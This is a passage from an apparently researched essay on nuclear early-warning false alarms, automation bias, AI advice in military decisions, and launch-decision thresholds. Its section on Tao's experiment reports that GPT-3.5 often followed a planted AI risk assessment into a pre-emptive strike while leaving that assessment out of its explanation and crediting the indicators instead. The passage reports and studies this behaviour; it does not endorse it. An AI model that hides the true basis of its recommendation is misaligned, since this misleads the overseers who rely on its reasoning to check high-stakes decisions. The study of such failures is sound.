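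A list of past false alarms is also biased the other way, towards successes, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war would probably not be available for study. Even without this bias, five successes would prove little. If each alarm had the same independent probability p of ending in a launch, the chance of five safe outcomes would be (1 − p)⁵, which stays above 5%, the usual threshold in statistics, for any p up to about 45%. The true figure is probably far lower, but the evidence for that is how quickly officers came to doubt the alarms of 1979 and 1980, rather than the number of safe outcomes.

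All five cases on the list were false alarms, so a commander who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right each time. For this reason, the check behind each judgement matters more than whether the judgement was correct.

| Alarm | What the screens showed | Fault | Forces that moved | What exposed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Dozens of missiles, by later accounts | Radar echoes from the Moon | None documented; NORAD reportedly at its highest alert level | Officials identified the Moon; exact check unknown | Unknown |
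| NORAD, November 1979 | A mass attack, including over 200 submarine missiles | Test scenario on live displays | Ten fighters and the president's command plane | Satellite and radar data showed nothing | Doubts within 1 minute; judged false in 6 to 8 |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers, from 2 to 2,020 | Faulty chip in message equipment | Bomber and tanker crews started engines; Pacific Command's plane took off | Empty sensor data, erratic numbers, displays that disagreed | Doubts within minutes; 32 to close |
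| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Five missiles, one after another | Sunlight, probably reflected from high clouds | None reported | Petrov judged the attack too small | Unknown; perhaps under 10 minutes |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | One rocket resembling a Trident | Real research rocket misidentified | None reported; Yeltsin activated his nuclear football | Satellites detected no ICBMs; the track proved harmless | About 10 minutes |

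## Why operators and commanders defer to the machine

Officers caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing their displays with other data. People often fail to make that comparison even when the other data are in front of them. Psychologists studied the problem in the 1990s, largely in aviation, where computers were taking over more of the work of flying. In 1996 Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka called the use of automated aids a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people use the machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for themselves.

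In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task. Some had only the instruments, while others also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and people who had it monitored less well than those with only the instruments. They made errors of omission, missing events that the computer failed to report, and errors of commission, following wrong recommendations even though accurate instruments contradicted them.

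### How people come to rely on a machine

Checking a machine takes attention, and if the machine is usually right, most checks find nothing and seem wasted. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that people under automation bias watch both the machine and the task less closely. One of their examples is Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's driver-assistance system in 2016. He admitted that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

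Experience then reinforces the habit of skipping checks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check would expose an error on one shift in 10,000. Someone who skipped it on 1,000 shifts would have about a 90% chance of never having missed an error. The check would look useless to that person, although it would be as valuable as on the first day.

More accurate machines can make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. For example, if a machine's errors fall from ten a year to two, but the share that its crew catches falls from 90% to 40%, uncaught errors rise from 1 to 1.2 a year. Missile warning is an extreme case, because a screen that shows no attack has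 been right every day of every crew member's career.

Time pressure also encourages deference, because the machine's output is available at once and checking it takes time. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, treat the effects of time limits and task difficulty as well established. Marsh allowed 30 seconds for the NORAD commander's assessment, which leaves little time for a check.

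When several people and a machine share a judgement, each person can assume that somebody else has done the checking. Suppose an officer working alone would miss a machine's error 30% of the time. Two officers who checked independently would both miss it only 9% of the time. But if each relaxed because the other was there and missed the error 60% of the time, both would miss it 36% of the time, more often than one officer working alone.

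Blame also affects whether operators defer to the machine. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite in the West Point study, people judge harm from inaction less harshly than the same harm from action. In a warning center, passing on the machine's report feels like inaction because it follows procedure, while withholding it is a personal decision. Under the US instruction of 2011, withholding a valid report also counts as a mission failure.

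People can also trust a finished display or a standard report more than its evidence warrants. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Those relying on the system found it easier to believe that hundreds of branch operators had turned to theft and fraud than that the computer was wrong.

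A polished output also hides how it was produced. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating (2026) in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, but that with AI it is "so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see its origins. A simpler case of the same problem occurred in 1980, when faulty NORAD messages sent random numbers to command posts in the format of a real attack warning.

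### Distrust after false alarms

People can also rely on a machine too little. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when someone prefers their own judgement to a machine's despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Horowitz and Kahn note that a single failure can cause this, citing research in which distrust rose after a failure even if the system was normally very reliable. Defense Secretary Brown worried about such distrust after the alarms of June 1980.

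Losing some confidence after false alarms is reasonable. In the earlier example, the satellite raised a false alarm in 1 of 10,000 quiet ten-minute periods, or about five times a year. If a crew experiences fifty a year instead, the true rate is closer to 1 in 1,000, and the likelihood ratio of an alarm falls from 9,900 to 990. One alarm in a crisis would then raise the probability of an attack to about 9% instead of 50%. The crew would still be wrong to stop examining alarms, because a 9% chance of nuclear attack is far too high to dismiss before the radar data arrive.

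An organisation may show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, because its members have seen different samples of the machine's output. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues reason that strong automation bias leaves no room for algorithm aversion, which may hold for one person's attitude to one machine. But of the 999 possible threats that Marsh counted for 1977 to 1983, only six led to a threat assessment conference. Someone who worked in the warning center throughout those years could have watched hundreds of apparent threats come to nothing, while a senior officer who joined only at that stage may have dealt with one or none. The crew could therefore become too quick to dismiss an alarm that the officer would be too ready to believe.

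The same operator can ignore the machine's alarms out of distrust and still trust a quiet screen without checking it. Both habits save effort, and both make a missed attack more likely.

People's existing beliefs may determine whether they trust a machine too much or too little. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop in which participants, including military advisers, worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with AI-generated inputs. Participants trusted the AI when it supported their views and dismissed it when it did not. The workshop was designed to provoke discussion and had no control group, so it cannot establish how common this is. If warning crews behave the same way, they will be too ready to dismiss an alarm in calm times and too ready to believe one in a crisis.

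### Experiments with AI advice on military decisions

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this question, published in its final form in 2024. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant tried to identify an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Horowitz and Kahn compared the two answers to measure how much people relied on the advice.

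People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a slight grasp of a subject overrate their understanding of it. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the answers.

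Horowitz and Kahn defended testing ordinary adults by arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, and they saw no reason to expect the public to do the task differently. The West Point study casts some doubt on that assumption. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course to take the same test, and 236 completed it. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and used the algorithm's advice more appropriately than 702 members of the earlier public sample who were similar in age and education.

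It is not clear why the cadets relied less on machines. Kahn and colleagues had reasons to expect either result. Officers might rely on machines more because modern combat is fast, they know their own limits, or they lack technical training in AI. Cadets might rely on them less because West Point teaches them about AI and decision-making, and because they expect to use such systems where lives are at stake. The result supports the second argument, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused it.

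Timing is another possible explanation. Horowitz and Kahn released their results by June 2023, so the public took the test at least about two years before the cadets did. Many people gained experience with chatbots in between, and Horowitz and Kahn found that experience changes how much people rely on AI. The cadets were also volunteers who answered a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They had not yet commanded anyone and faced no consequences for wrong answers.

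Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes another experiment that resembled nuclear warning much more closely. Its 113 participants went through five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the probability of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

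Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment based on the same 25 indicators. Tao had manipulated the assessment, but participants believed it came from a language model trained on military data. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the assessment gave a 67% chance of a launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike. The headcounts in the results below are the only ones that fit the published percentages and the total of 113.

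| Group | Share that launched in the fifth crisis | Implied headcount |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assessment | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI assessment, reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI assessment, clearly wrong in one of the first four | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

Participants trusted the machine more than its four correct results justified. A machine that is right only 80% of the time will still be right four times in a row in about 41% of cases. The machine's assessment also contained no new data, since participants could read all 25 indicators themselves. Treating it as separate confirmation would be counting the same evidence twice. Participants tended to launch once they put the chance of an enemy launch at about 61%, so anyone who adopted the machine's estimate of 67% would have been above that threshold.

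The groups were small, so by the usual statistical standard the true difference between the first two could be anywhere from about 4 to 40 percentage points. About two-thirds of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise. Tao also points out that no group received the same advice from a human expert. People might have followed any confident adviser, whether human or machine.

Tao then gave the same crises to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Neither launched in the fifth crisis without the AI assessment. With an assessment that had been reliable so far, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation omitted the assessment and described the indicators themselves as high-risk. Both models are old, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. But a second AI system that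 can read the first one's assessment may repeat its error and give a different reason for it.

Inattention may not fully explain such results. According to Defense One (2026), researchers at the Wharton business school found in January 2026 that people followed a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". If the finding holds in military work, an operator could notice that the machine contradicts the evidence and still follow the machine.

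### Patriot and Aegis

Experiments test individuals, but armed forces can also train a whole organisation to defer. The Georgetown study by Kahn and colleagues compares two US air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both use radar to detect aircraft and missiles, guide missiles to shoot them down, and let the crew choose how much to automate. A crew can identify each radar track itself or let the computer do so. The computer can then pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire on its own unless a person stops it.

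During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air-defense system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In one, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system. In the other two, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of human and machine failures, including problems with the displays, the software and the way the Army operated the system.

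Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default and stressed how little time a Patriot crew has to decide about a ballistic missile. Training relied more on rote drills than on judgement. Patriot had also succeeded in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave crews a reason to trust it. According to research that Kahn and colleagues quote, operators became biased toward "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

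In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and fired only after a person confirmed the engagement. This step added no protection because neither the guidance nor the drills had built a habit of checking. The crews' habits also suited ballistic missiles better than aircraft. A crew that learns to confirm at once because a missile leaves no time may do the same with an aircraft, even when there is time to look again.

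The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors identify each Aegis track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be malfunctioning, but it still instructs that if time is short and no correct reply comes, the crew "must assume that the contact is an enemy".

In 1988, during the war between Iran and Iraq, the crew of an early Aegis ship, the USS Vincennes, shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Writers disagree about whether the crew trusted the machine too much or too little. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, writes that Aegis identified the airliner as a military jet and that the crew trusted the system too much to object. According to the Georgetown study, analysis of the incident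 found that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending.

The Georgetown version is more convincing because it specifies what the system registered and what the crew reported. Even so, the crew may not have distrusted the system. The West Point study says the crew rejected the correct output, but the Georgetown study says only that the crew did not seem to recognise it. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. A crew under that much stress could have overlooked the information without deciding against it.

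Kahn and colleagues conclude from the comparison that an organisation's policies affect how much its people defer, and that neither approach prevents every accident. The first conclusion is well supported for Patriot but less so for the Navy, because the 1991 manual appeared after the Vincennes disaster and cannot establish how crews trained before it. The comparison also does not show which approach is safer, because three incidents against one mean little without knowing how many chances each system had to make such an error.

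Some apparent cases of automation bias may reflect a commander's policy. Keating cites a report that Israeli soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that selected bombing targets in Gaza. The West Point study disputes early claims that operators had only seconds to check a target, and attributes the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If that is right, more careful checking by operators might have made little difference, because commanders had already accepted a certain rate of error.

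### The Chinese ship incident of 2026

A September 2026 CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The story relies on unnamed sources and does not concern missile warning, but if it is accurate, it is a recent example of how people can give a machine's error more authority as it passes through an organisation.

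Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials examined the report more closely and discovered the error.

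The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. The claim was recognisably a chatbot's answer on the analyst's screen, but in the standard format it resembled the reports that commanders were used to treating as reliable. To Keating, the incident appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. That description may fit the analyst, although nobody has published what the analyst checked. It fits the commanders less well, because they may not have known that a machine was involved and may have been trusting their own intelligence service instead.

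Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how the military must verify AI-generated information before acting on it. Several veteran intelligence officials also thought AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts used to such tools might trust them too readily. These are opinions about the wider service, but they fit two explanations for deference, time pressure and long experience with a machine that is usually right.

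The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and did not say what the ship was carrying or where it was going. CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits more experienced analysts with catching the mistake, but according to Keating, CNN's report does not establish how the error was found. One source's claim that the intelligence report "almost started a war" is a guess about how China would have reacted.

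Three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate this incident and a reported targeting failure in Iran. The material the senators released does not independently establish either failure, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

The late check was possible because a ship moves slowly. Officials could hold back the boarding party while someone rechecked the report, but a president with seven minutes to decide would not have time for that. However, the US procedure for homeland missile warning requires confirmation by a second type of sensor, and nothing published suggests that the report on the ship needed comparable confirmation before it circulated.

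### Whether warning crews are more or less prone to the bias

Warning crews differ from most people in these experiments because the military selects them, drills them and has them work in teams. They know how false alarms arise, and they can call a sensor site or another command post. The West Point result suggests military education may help. Tao adds that if people defer to a machine to save effort, they should make much more effort when the stakes are nuclear war. Senior decision-makers may also be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. In 1979 and 1980, officers doubted the displays within minutes, which supports this view.

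But no crew member has seen a real attack, and nearly all the alarms that crews do see are false. Tao's participants deferred after four good results, while a crew may have seen years of good results. A real warning system may also process thousands of indicators, too many for anyone to read in the time available, whereas Tao's participants had only 25. Stress and time pressure would also be far greater than in any survey.

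Professional skill does not remove the danger. In the Georgetown study, Kahn and colleagues discuss Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. They did not recognise the stall although the computer was announcing it, partly because so many other alerts were going off. Automation had made stalls uncommon, so pilots had little practice with them. Warning crews practise for attacks far more often than pilots met real stalls, but they practise with simulated data. Patriot drills show that practice can also teach people to confirm what the system reports without checking it.

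Working in teams protects against automation bias less reliably than it seems to. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested two-person crews in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) and found them as likely as people working alone to miss events the machine failed to report and to follow its wrong directions. In the workshop that Pogrebna and Paul describe, confident speakers often influenced the outcome more than the data did, and participants noted that hierarchies can silence dissent. Warning crews are hierarchical and have very little time for dissent. Separate command posts are a better check than more people at one screen, if their data arrive by separate routes.

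The experiments therefore give good reason to expect some automation bias in warning crews, but they provide no basis for estimating how much, so Tao's 31% is not a forecast for NORAD. On calm days, the greater risks are probably that crews will trust a screen showing no threat too much and doubt an alarm too much, because years of experience encourage both. In a crisis, crews have more reason to believe an alarm and less time to test it, so the risk of acting on a false one grows. No published experiment has tested serving warning crews under either condition.

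The case for lower risk is also mostly about crews, while the decision to launch belongs to the president. Presidents are not elected for their skill at judging sensor data, and they lack the crews' regular experience of false alarms. They receive a short briefing that others prepare from processed data. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve applies to national leaders, a leader who knows a little about the technology may be more likely to over-rely on it than one who knows nothing or a great deal.

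## How wrong data leads to rash action or to none

A leader who believes a warning exactly as much as it deserves still has to decide how probable an attack must be before firing is better than waiting. That depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability of an attack, L the loss from launching on a false alarm, and W the extra loss from waiting during a real attack. Launching has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, and waiting has one of p × W. Launching is therefore the smaller loss only if:

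p > L / (L + W)

Under this rule, the odds of an attack must exceed L divided by W. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) compared striking with waiting in much the same way, looking for the probability of an enemy attack at which a government would be indifferent between them.

L is enormous because launching on a false alarm starts a nuclear war. W is smaller than it first appears because, in a real attack, the incoming warheads will land whatever the leader does. W therefore includes only the additional losses from waiting: the missiles destroyed in their silos, perhaps the ability to order retaliation at all, and any damage those missiles could have prevented.

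If L is 100 times W, the threshold is 100/101, or 99%. With the invented error rates used earlier, a satellite alarm in a crisis gives a 50% probability of attack, and alarms from both a satellite and a radar whose errors overlap by 10% give 91%. Neither is high enough to justify a launch. The table shows how the answer changes with the ratio of L to W.

| L compared with W | Threshold | Crisis readings that reach it |
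|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times as large | 99.99% | None; two independent alarms fall just short |
| 100 times as large | 99% | Satellite and radar, fully independent |
| 5 times as large | 83% | Satellite and radar, even with a 10% overlap in errors |
| Half as large | 33% | One satellite alarm |

The rule applies at the last moment when a launch is still possible. Until then, a leader can wait for the radar without losing any missiles.

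### What raises and lowers the threshold

A government that fears losing its missiles needs less evidence to justify launching them. If it decides that waiting would do 20 times as much harm as it had thought, L falls from 100 times W to 5 times W, and two alarms with overlapping errors become enough to justify a launch. About one in eleven launches on such evidence would be a response to a false alarm. Submarines hidden at sea have the opposite effect, because they can retaliate after the silos are destroyed. If they cut W to a hundredth of its former value, even two independent alarms in a crisis would not quite justify launching.

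Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, centered his account of accidental war on decisions. "Accidents do not cause war," he wrote. "Decisions cause war." A state can protect its ability to retaliate by getting warning in time to launch, or by building forces that survive without warning. Schelling pointed out that the two compete for money, and that only the second lets a leader wait when the evidence is ambiguous. Survivable forces also give the adversary less reason to fear a hasty launch, and so less reason to fire first. He gave the example of keeping bombers constantly in the air, which may cause more accidents but could still make accidental war less likely, because the state has less need to react at once.

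A government can also be wrong about W, which is as dangerous as a bad sensor reading. In 1983 many US officials believed that a Soviet first strike could destroy nearly all the Minuteman missiles. Bunn and Tsipis reconstructed the calculation behind this belief in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (1983). A Soviet warhead of about half a megaton, with half of all shots landing within 250 metres of the target, had a 63% chance of destroying a silo. Two warheads had an 86% chance, so 2,000 could destroy nearly 90% of 1,000 silos. But if a quarter of the missiles failed, the figure fell to 72%. Aiming errors shared by many missiles, and explosions that destroyed later incoming warheads, added more uncertainty. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders could not be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half the force. Land-based missiles were in any case only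 a quarter of US strategic forces.

The argument concerns what an attacker could count on, whereas a frightened defender may plan for the worst case. Missiles have also become more accurate since 1983. Still, the argument suggests that a US president at the time who assumed the silos were almost certain to be destroyed would have set the threshold too low.

Russia has more reason to worry because it relies more heavily on land-based missiles. Barrett reports that Russian concern grew after two US analysts argued in 2006 that the United States might be able to disarm Russia in a first strike. For this reason, some Russian analysts want to keep the option of launching on warning. Barrett adds that leaders may keep this option even if their warning system deteriorates, and use it with worse data.

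The formula leaves out escalation and deterrence. If firing during a limited attack would provoke a much larger one, waiting is better even when the attack is real, so W is negative and no probability of attack justifies a launch. But a government known to have a very high threshold may look easier to attack, and neither L nor W includes that risk. Leaders can also put forces on alert instead of simply launching or waiting, and the threshold for that is far lower because a needless alert usually does little harm.

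### How one alarm can set off alerts on both sides

When US bomber crews started their engines as a precaution in June 1980, the only consequences were some burned fuel and lost sleep, because the times were calm. In a crisis, the adversary may detect engines starting or submarines leaving port and raise its own alert in response. If the first state detects that alert, its officers may take it as confirmation of the alarm they are already looking at.

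When an adversary raises its alert after the first state does, how strongly this suggests an attack depends on why the adversary did it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adversary would raise its alert before 90% of real attacks, but would also do so 80% of the time when no attack was planned, because it had detected the first state's alert. The likelihood ratio is then 90/80, or about 1.1. An officer who forgets that the first state raised its alert first might think that the adversary does so only 1% of the time without an attack, and use a ratio of 90.

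A radar might go dark at the start of half of all attacks. In a crisis, with links overloaded and equipment switching to unfamiliar modes, it might also go dark in 5% of ten-minute periods without an attack. The correct likelihood ratio for an outage is therefore 10 (50% divided by 5%). An officer who treats the outage as equal to a sensor alarm would instead use the alarm's ratio of 9,900.

| Event | Probability of attack, correctly judged | Probability if officers misread the events |
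|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm in a crisis | 50% | 50% |
| Adversary answers the first state's alert | 53% | 99% |
| Radar goes dark | 92% | More than 99.99% |

If the threshold for recommending a launch is 99%, only the mistaken officer would recommend one. If fear of losing the missiles has already lowered the threshold to 83%, both officers would recommend a launch, and the careful officer would be wrong in about one of every twelve such cases.

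The adversary reasons in the same way. It has no sensor alarm, but it has detected a nuclear power preparing its forces for no visible reason. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational governments could drive each other towards war like this, with each one's fear increasing the other's. In a simple version, each government has a 1% chance of attacking for reasons of its own, plus half the probability it assigns to an attack by the other. Both probabilities settle at 2%, or at 10% if each government adds nine-tenths instead of half. The increase comes entirely from how strongly each reacts to the other, since neither has become more aggressive.

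Ending the alerts is hard too. While both sides are on alert, each may be safe from surprise attack, but whichever relaxes first gives the other a chance to attack. In his 1960 article, Schelling argued that governments should plan in advance how to relax together, because false alarms are more likely during an extraordinary alert and people are more likely to take them seriously.

There is little history to test this against. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, report that in 1962 US forces spent 30 days on heightened alert over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Soviet forces were on alert for nearly the same period. Neither side launched, so mutual alerts need not end in war. But neither side then had satellites that could report a launch within a minute, so the quick exchange of alarms and answers described here could hardly have happened.

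A crisis that only one side recognises may be more dangerous than one both sides recognise. If one government thinks times are normal, it will see the other's alert as unprovoked. Barrett gives the 1983 NATO exercise Able Archer as an example.

### When a lost sensor counts as an attack

NORAD was willing to treat an unexplained outage in a crisis as a sign of attack, and Moscow had a similar policy. According to a book on Russia's nuclear forces, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, Russian doctrine allows leaders to consider a first strike if someone attacks key parts of the early-warning or command system. The rule is understandable, because an attacker would want to blind the defender first, but it is difficult to find out within minutes why a sensor has stopped.

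Barrett illustrates this with an imagined case. Russia has lost its only geostationary warning satellite, which stayed above one point on the equator, and technical problems and tight budgets rule out a replacement for at least a year. Several other warning satellites still work, but only one is in position to observe the northern United States. It detects flares near the US missile fields, which could be launches, burning gas or sunlight on high cloud. Then a piece of orbital debris hits this satellite and it stops transmitting. Coming right after the flares, the loss looks like sabotage. The two accidents are unrelated, but together they resemble an attack, and Russia has lost the satellite it needed to check what the flares were.

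A defender can correctly conclude that an enemy caused a radar outage and still misjudge what will follow. In a conventional war, an enemy might bomb a warning radar to protect its aircraft, with no intention of using nuclear weapons, and the defender might wrongly expect a nuclear strike.

The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that was designed to treat lost communications as evidence of an attack. According to Barrett, Western analysts disagree about how fully Moscow deployed it. In the usual account, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected a nuclear explosion and it lost contact with the national leadership, an officer in a bunker could order a launch with almost no other information. Perimeter was meant to reassure Soviet generals that retaliation would happen even if they waited, which lowers W. So it could make a launch on a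 false alarm less likely while creating a new way for one to happen.

One possible trigger for rash action is a meteor explosion mistaken for a nuclear one. In October 1990, US satellites detected an asteroid exploding over the Pacific with more than a kiloton of energy, and the Department of Defense took months to establish that it was not a nuclear event. About eight such explosions happen each year. If they are spread evenly over the Earth, one should occur within 100 km of Moscow about once in 2,000 years, and to trigger rash action it would also have to coincide with a crisis and a communications failure. A terrorist bomb or an attack by a third country is a more plausible trigger, because either could destroy communication links and set off the sensors at the same time.

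### Why leaders may not call the adversary

A call to the other capital is the easiest response to a doubtful warning, but officials can always find a reason to put it off. They may see nothing to discuss if the data seem to show a false alarm, no use in talking if the data seem to show a real attack, and nothing firm to say while officers are still checking. The records of the US alarms of 1979 and 1980 describe many calls between American command posts and none to Moscow.

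The threshold formula suggests that leaders should call early. If a needless call does one ten-thousandth of the harm that a necessary one would prevent, the threshold is about 0.01%. Using the earlier numbers, the probability after a single satellite alarm on a calm day is about 0.1%, ten times the threshold.

Calling the suspected attacker has serious drawbacks. The call takes time, and it might reveal weaknesses in the warning system or sound like an accusation. A denial is also weak evidence. If 95% of attackers and 99% of innocent governments would deny having launched, a denial lowers the probability of attack only from 50% to about 49%.

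But the adversary may be able to make a claim that officers can check by radar, such as "It is a research rocket, and it will come down near Spitsbergen in ten minutes." The caller can also explain its own alert before the other side has to guess the reason. Schelling saw value in telling an adversary that an accident had happened and asking it to take no action until the situation was clear. In November 1979 such a call could at least have explained why American fighters and the president's command plane had taken off.

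### Dismissing a true reading: Pearl Harbor, 1941

Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, observes that a warning system can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane and provoke a war, or mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing. The second error happened on Oahu on 7 December 1941. Shortly after 7 a.m., two US Army privates at a new radar station on the island's northern tip detected a very large group of aircraft about 210 km away. The echo was so big that one of them first checked whether the set was faulty. They telephoned the information center, where the officer on duty, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, was new to the work and almost alone. He knew that American B-17 bombers were due from California, and told the operators not to worry about the echo. By most accounts they had not told him that it probably represented more than 50 aircraft. The first bombs fell on Pearl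 Harbor at about 7:55.

The radar worked and its operators read it correctly, but the warning failed because the person who received it had a plausible innocent explanation and too little information to test it. Knowing the number of aircraft would have helped, because a handful of bombers could not have produced such an echo. Nuclear warning crews also compare detections with expected flights, and they could make the same mistake if a real missile appeared where they expected a test.

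The case also shows how a chain of checks can lose a true warning. If a warning must pass through three people, and each independently relays 90% of true warnings, the chain stops 27% of them. People who have handled many false alarms may stop a larger share.

The Pearl Harbor case is a poor argument for launching nuclear weapons more readily. Tyler could have alerted the fighters and gun crews, and a false alarm would only have disrupted their Sunday morning. If a needless alert did a thousandth of the harm that an alert would prevent in a real raid, a 0.1% chance of a raid would have justified one. A probability that low could not justify a nuclear launch. A country with nuclear-armed submarines at sea could also still retaliate after dismissing a real warning. Finally, people remember this contact because it was real, and nobody has counted the contacts that officers correctly dismissed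 in the same weeks.

### Slow communication: India and Pakistan, 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew for nearly seven minutes, more than three of them over Pakistani territory, and crashed near Mian Channu without killing anyone. Pakistan's military publicly described the flight the next day. India's defence ministry acknowledged the launch only on 11 March, although the two armies have a hotline for urgent messages. Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately.

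India has not explained the delay, so we can only guess whether officials were still checking, were embarrassed or thought the matter closed. If they waited to get the facts right, they did not succeed. The ministry's statement blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, but in August the air force dismissed three officers and held them mainly responsible for departing from standard procedures. India could have sent a much shorter and more useful message within minutes, saying that it had fired one missile by mistake and that no others would follow.

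The incident shows that a nuclear-armed state may leave another without an official explanation for two days after its missile has landed there, and that this silence need not provoke retaliation. It is weaker evidence about nuclear warning than some commentary suggests, because it involved a single missile with no live warhead, the two countries were not in an acute crisis, and nothing published shows that Pakistani leaders mistook it for the start of a nuclear attack. The flight lasted under seven minutes, so even a prompt call might have come after the impact. The silent government had also fired the missile itself and knew there had been a launch, whereas a government looking at an ambiguous alarm has less to report.

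### A model of war by false alarm

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the yearly probability of a US or Russian launch in response to a mistaken warning. Their method is a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. The launch is at the top of the tree, and the two branches below it cover calm periods and crises.

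In the calm branch, a false alarm leads to a launch only if it is serious enough for a threat assessment conference, officers escalate it to the conference that includes the president, and the president orders a launch. The model treats Russian procedures as equivalent. The crisis branch has the same steps but also includes minor alarms that are still unresolved when leaders must decide. In both branches, a nuclear terrorist attack that resembles a missile attack can also start the sequence.

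For each kind of false alarm, the model multiplies its yearly rate by the probabilities of the steps that must follow for a mistaken launch to occur. The results add up to a total yearly rate x, and the probability of at least one mistaken launch in a year is 1 − e^(−x). The chance that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is e^(−w/y), where w is the decision time and y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm.

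If y is 3.5 minutes, its most likely value, the share of alarms left unresolved depends heavily on decision time. Russian leaders facing an apparent ICBM attack in a crisis have about 16 minutes to decide, and 1% of alarms would remain unresolved. US leaders facing submarine missiles have about 3.25 minutes, and 40% would remain unresolved. For Russian leaders facing submarine missiles, the model's most likely decision time is effectively zero, so almost every alarm would remain unresolved.

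The main inputs are these:

| Input | Values | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Minor alarms per country per year | 43 to 255 | NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983 |
| Serious alarms per country per year | 0 or 2 | The same counts |
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Chance that leaders launch in calm times | 1 in 3 on average | The Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
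| Chance that leaders launch in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 1 | No cases |

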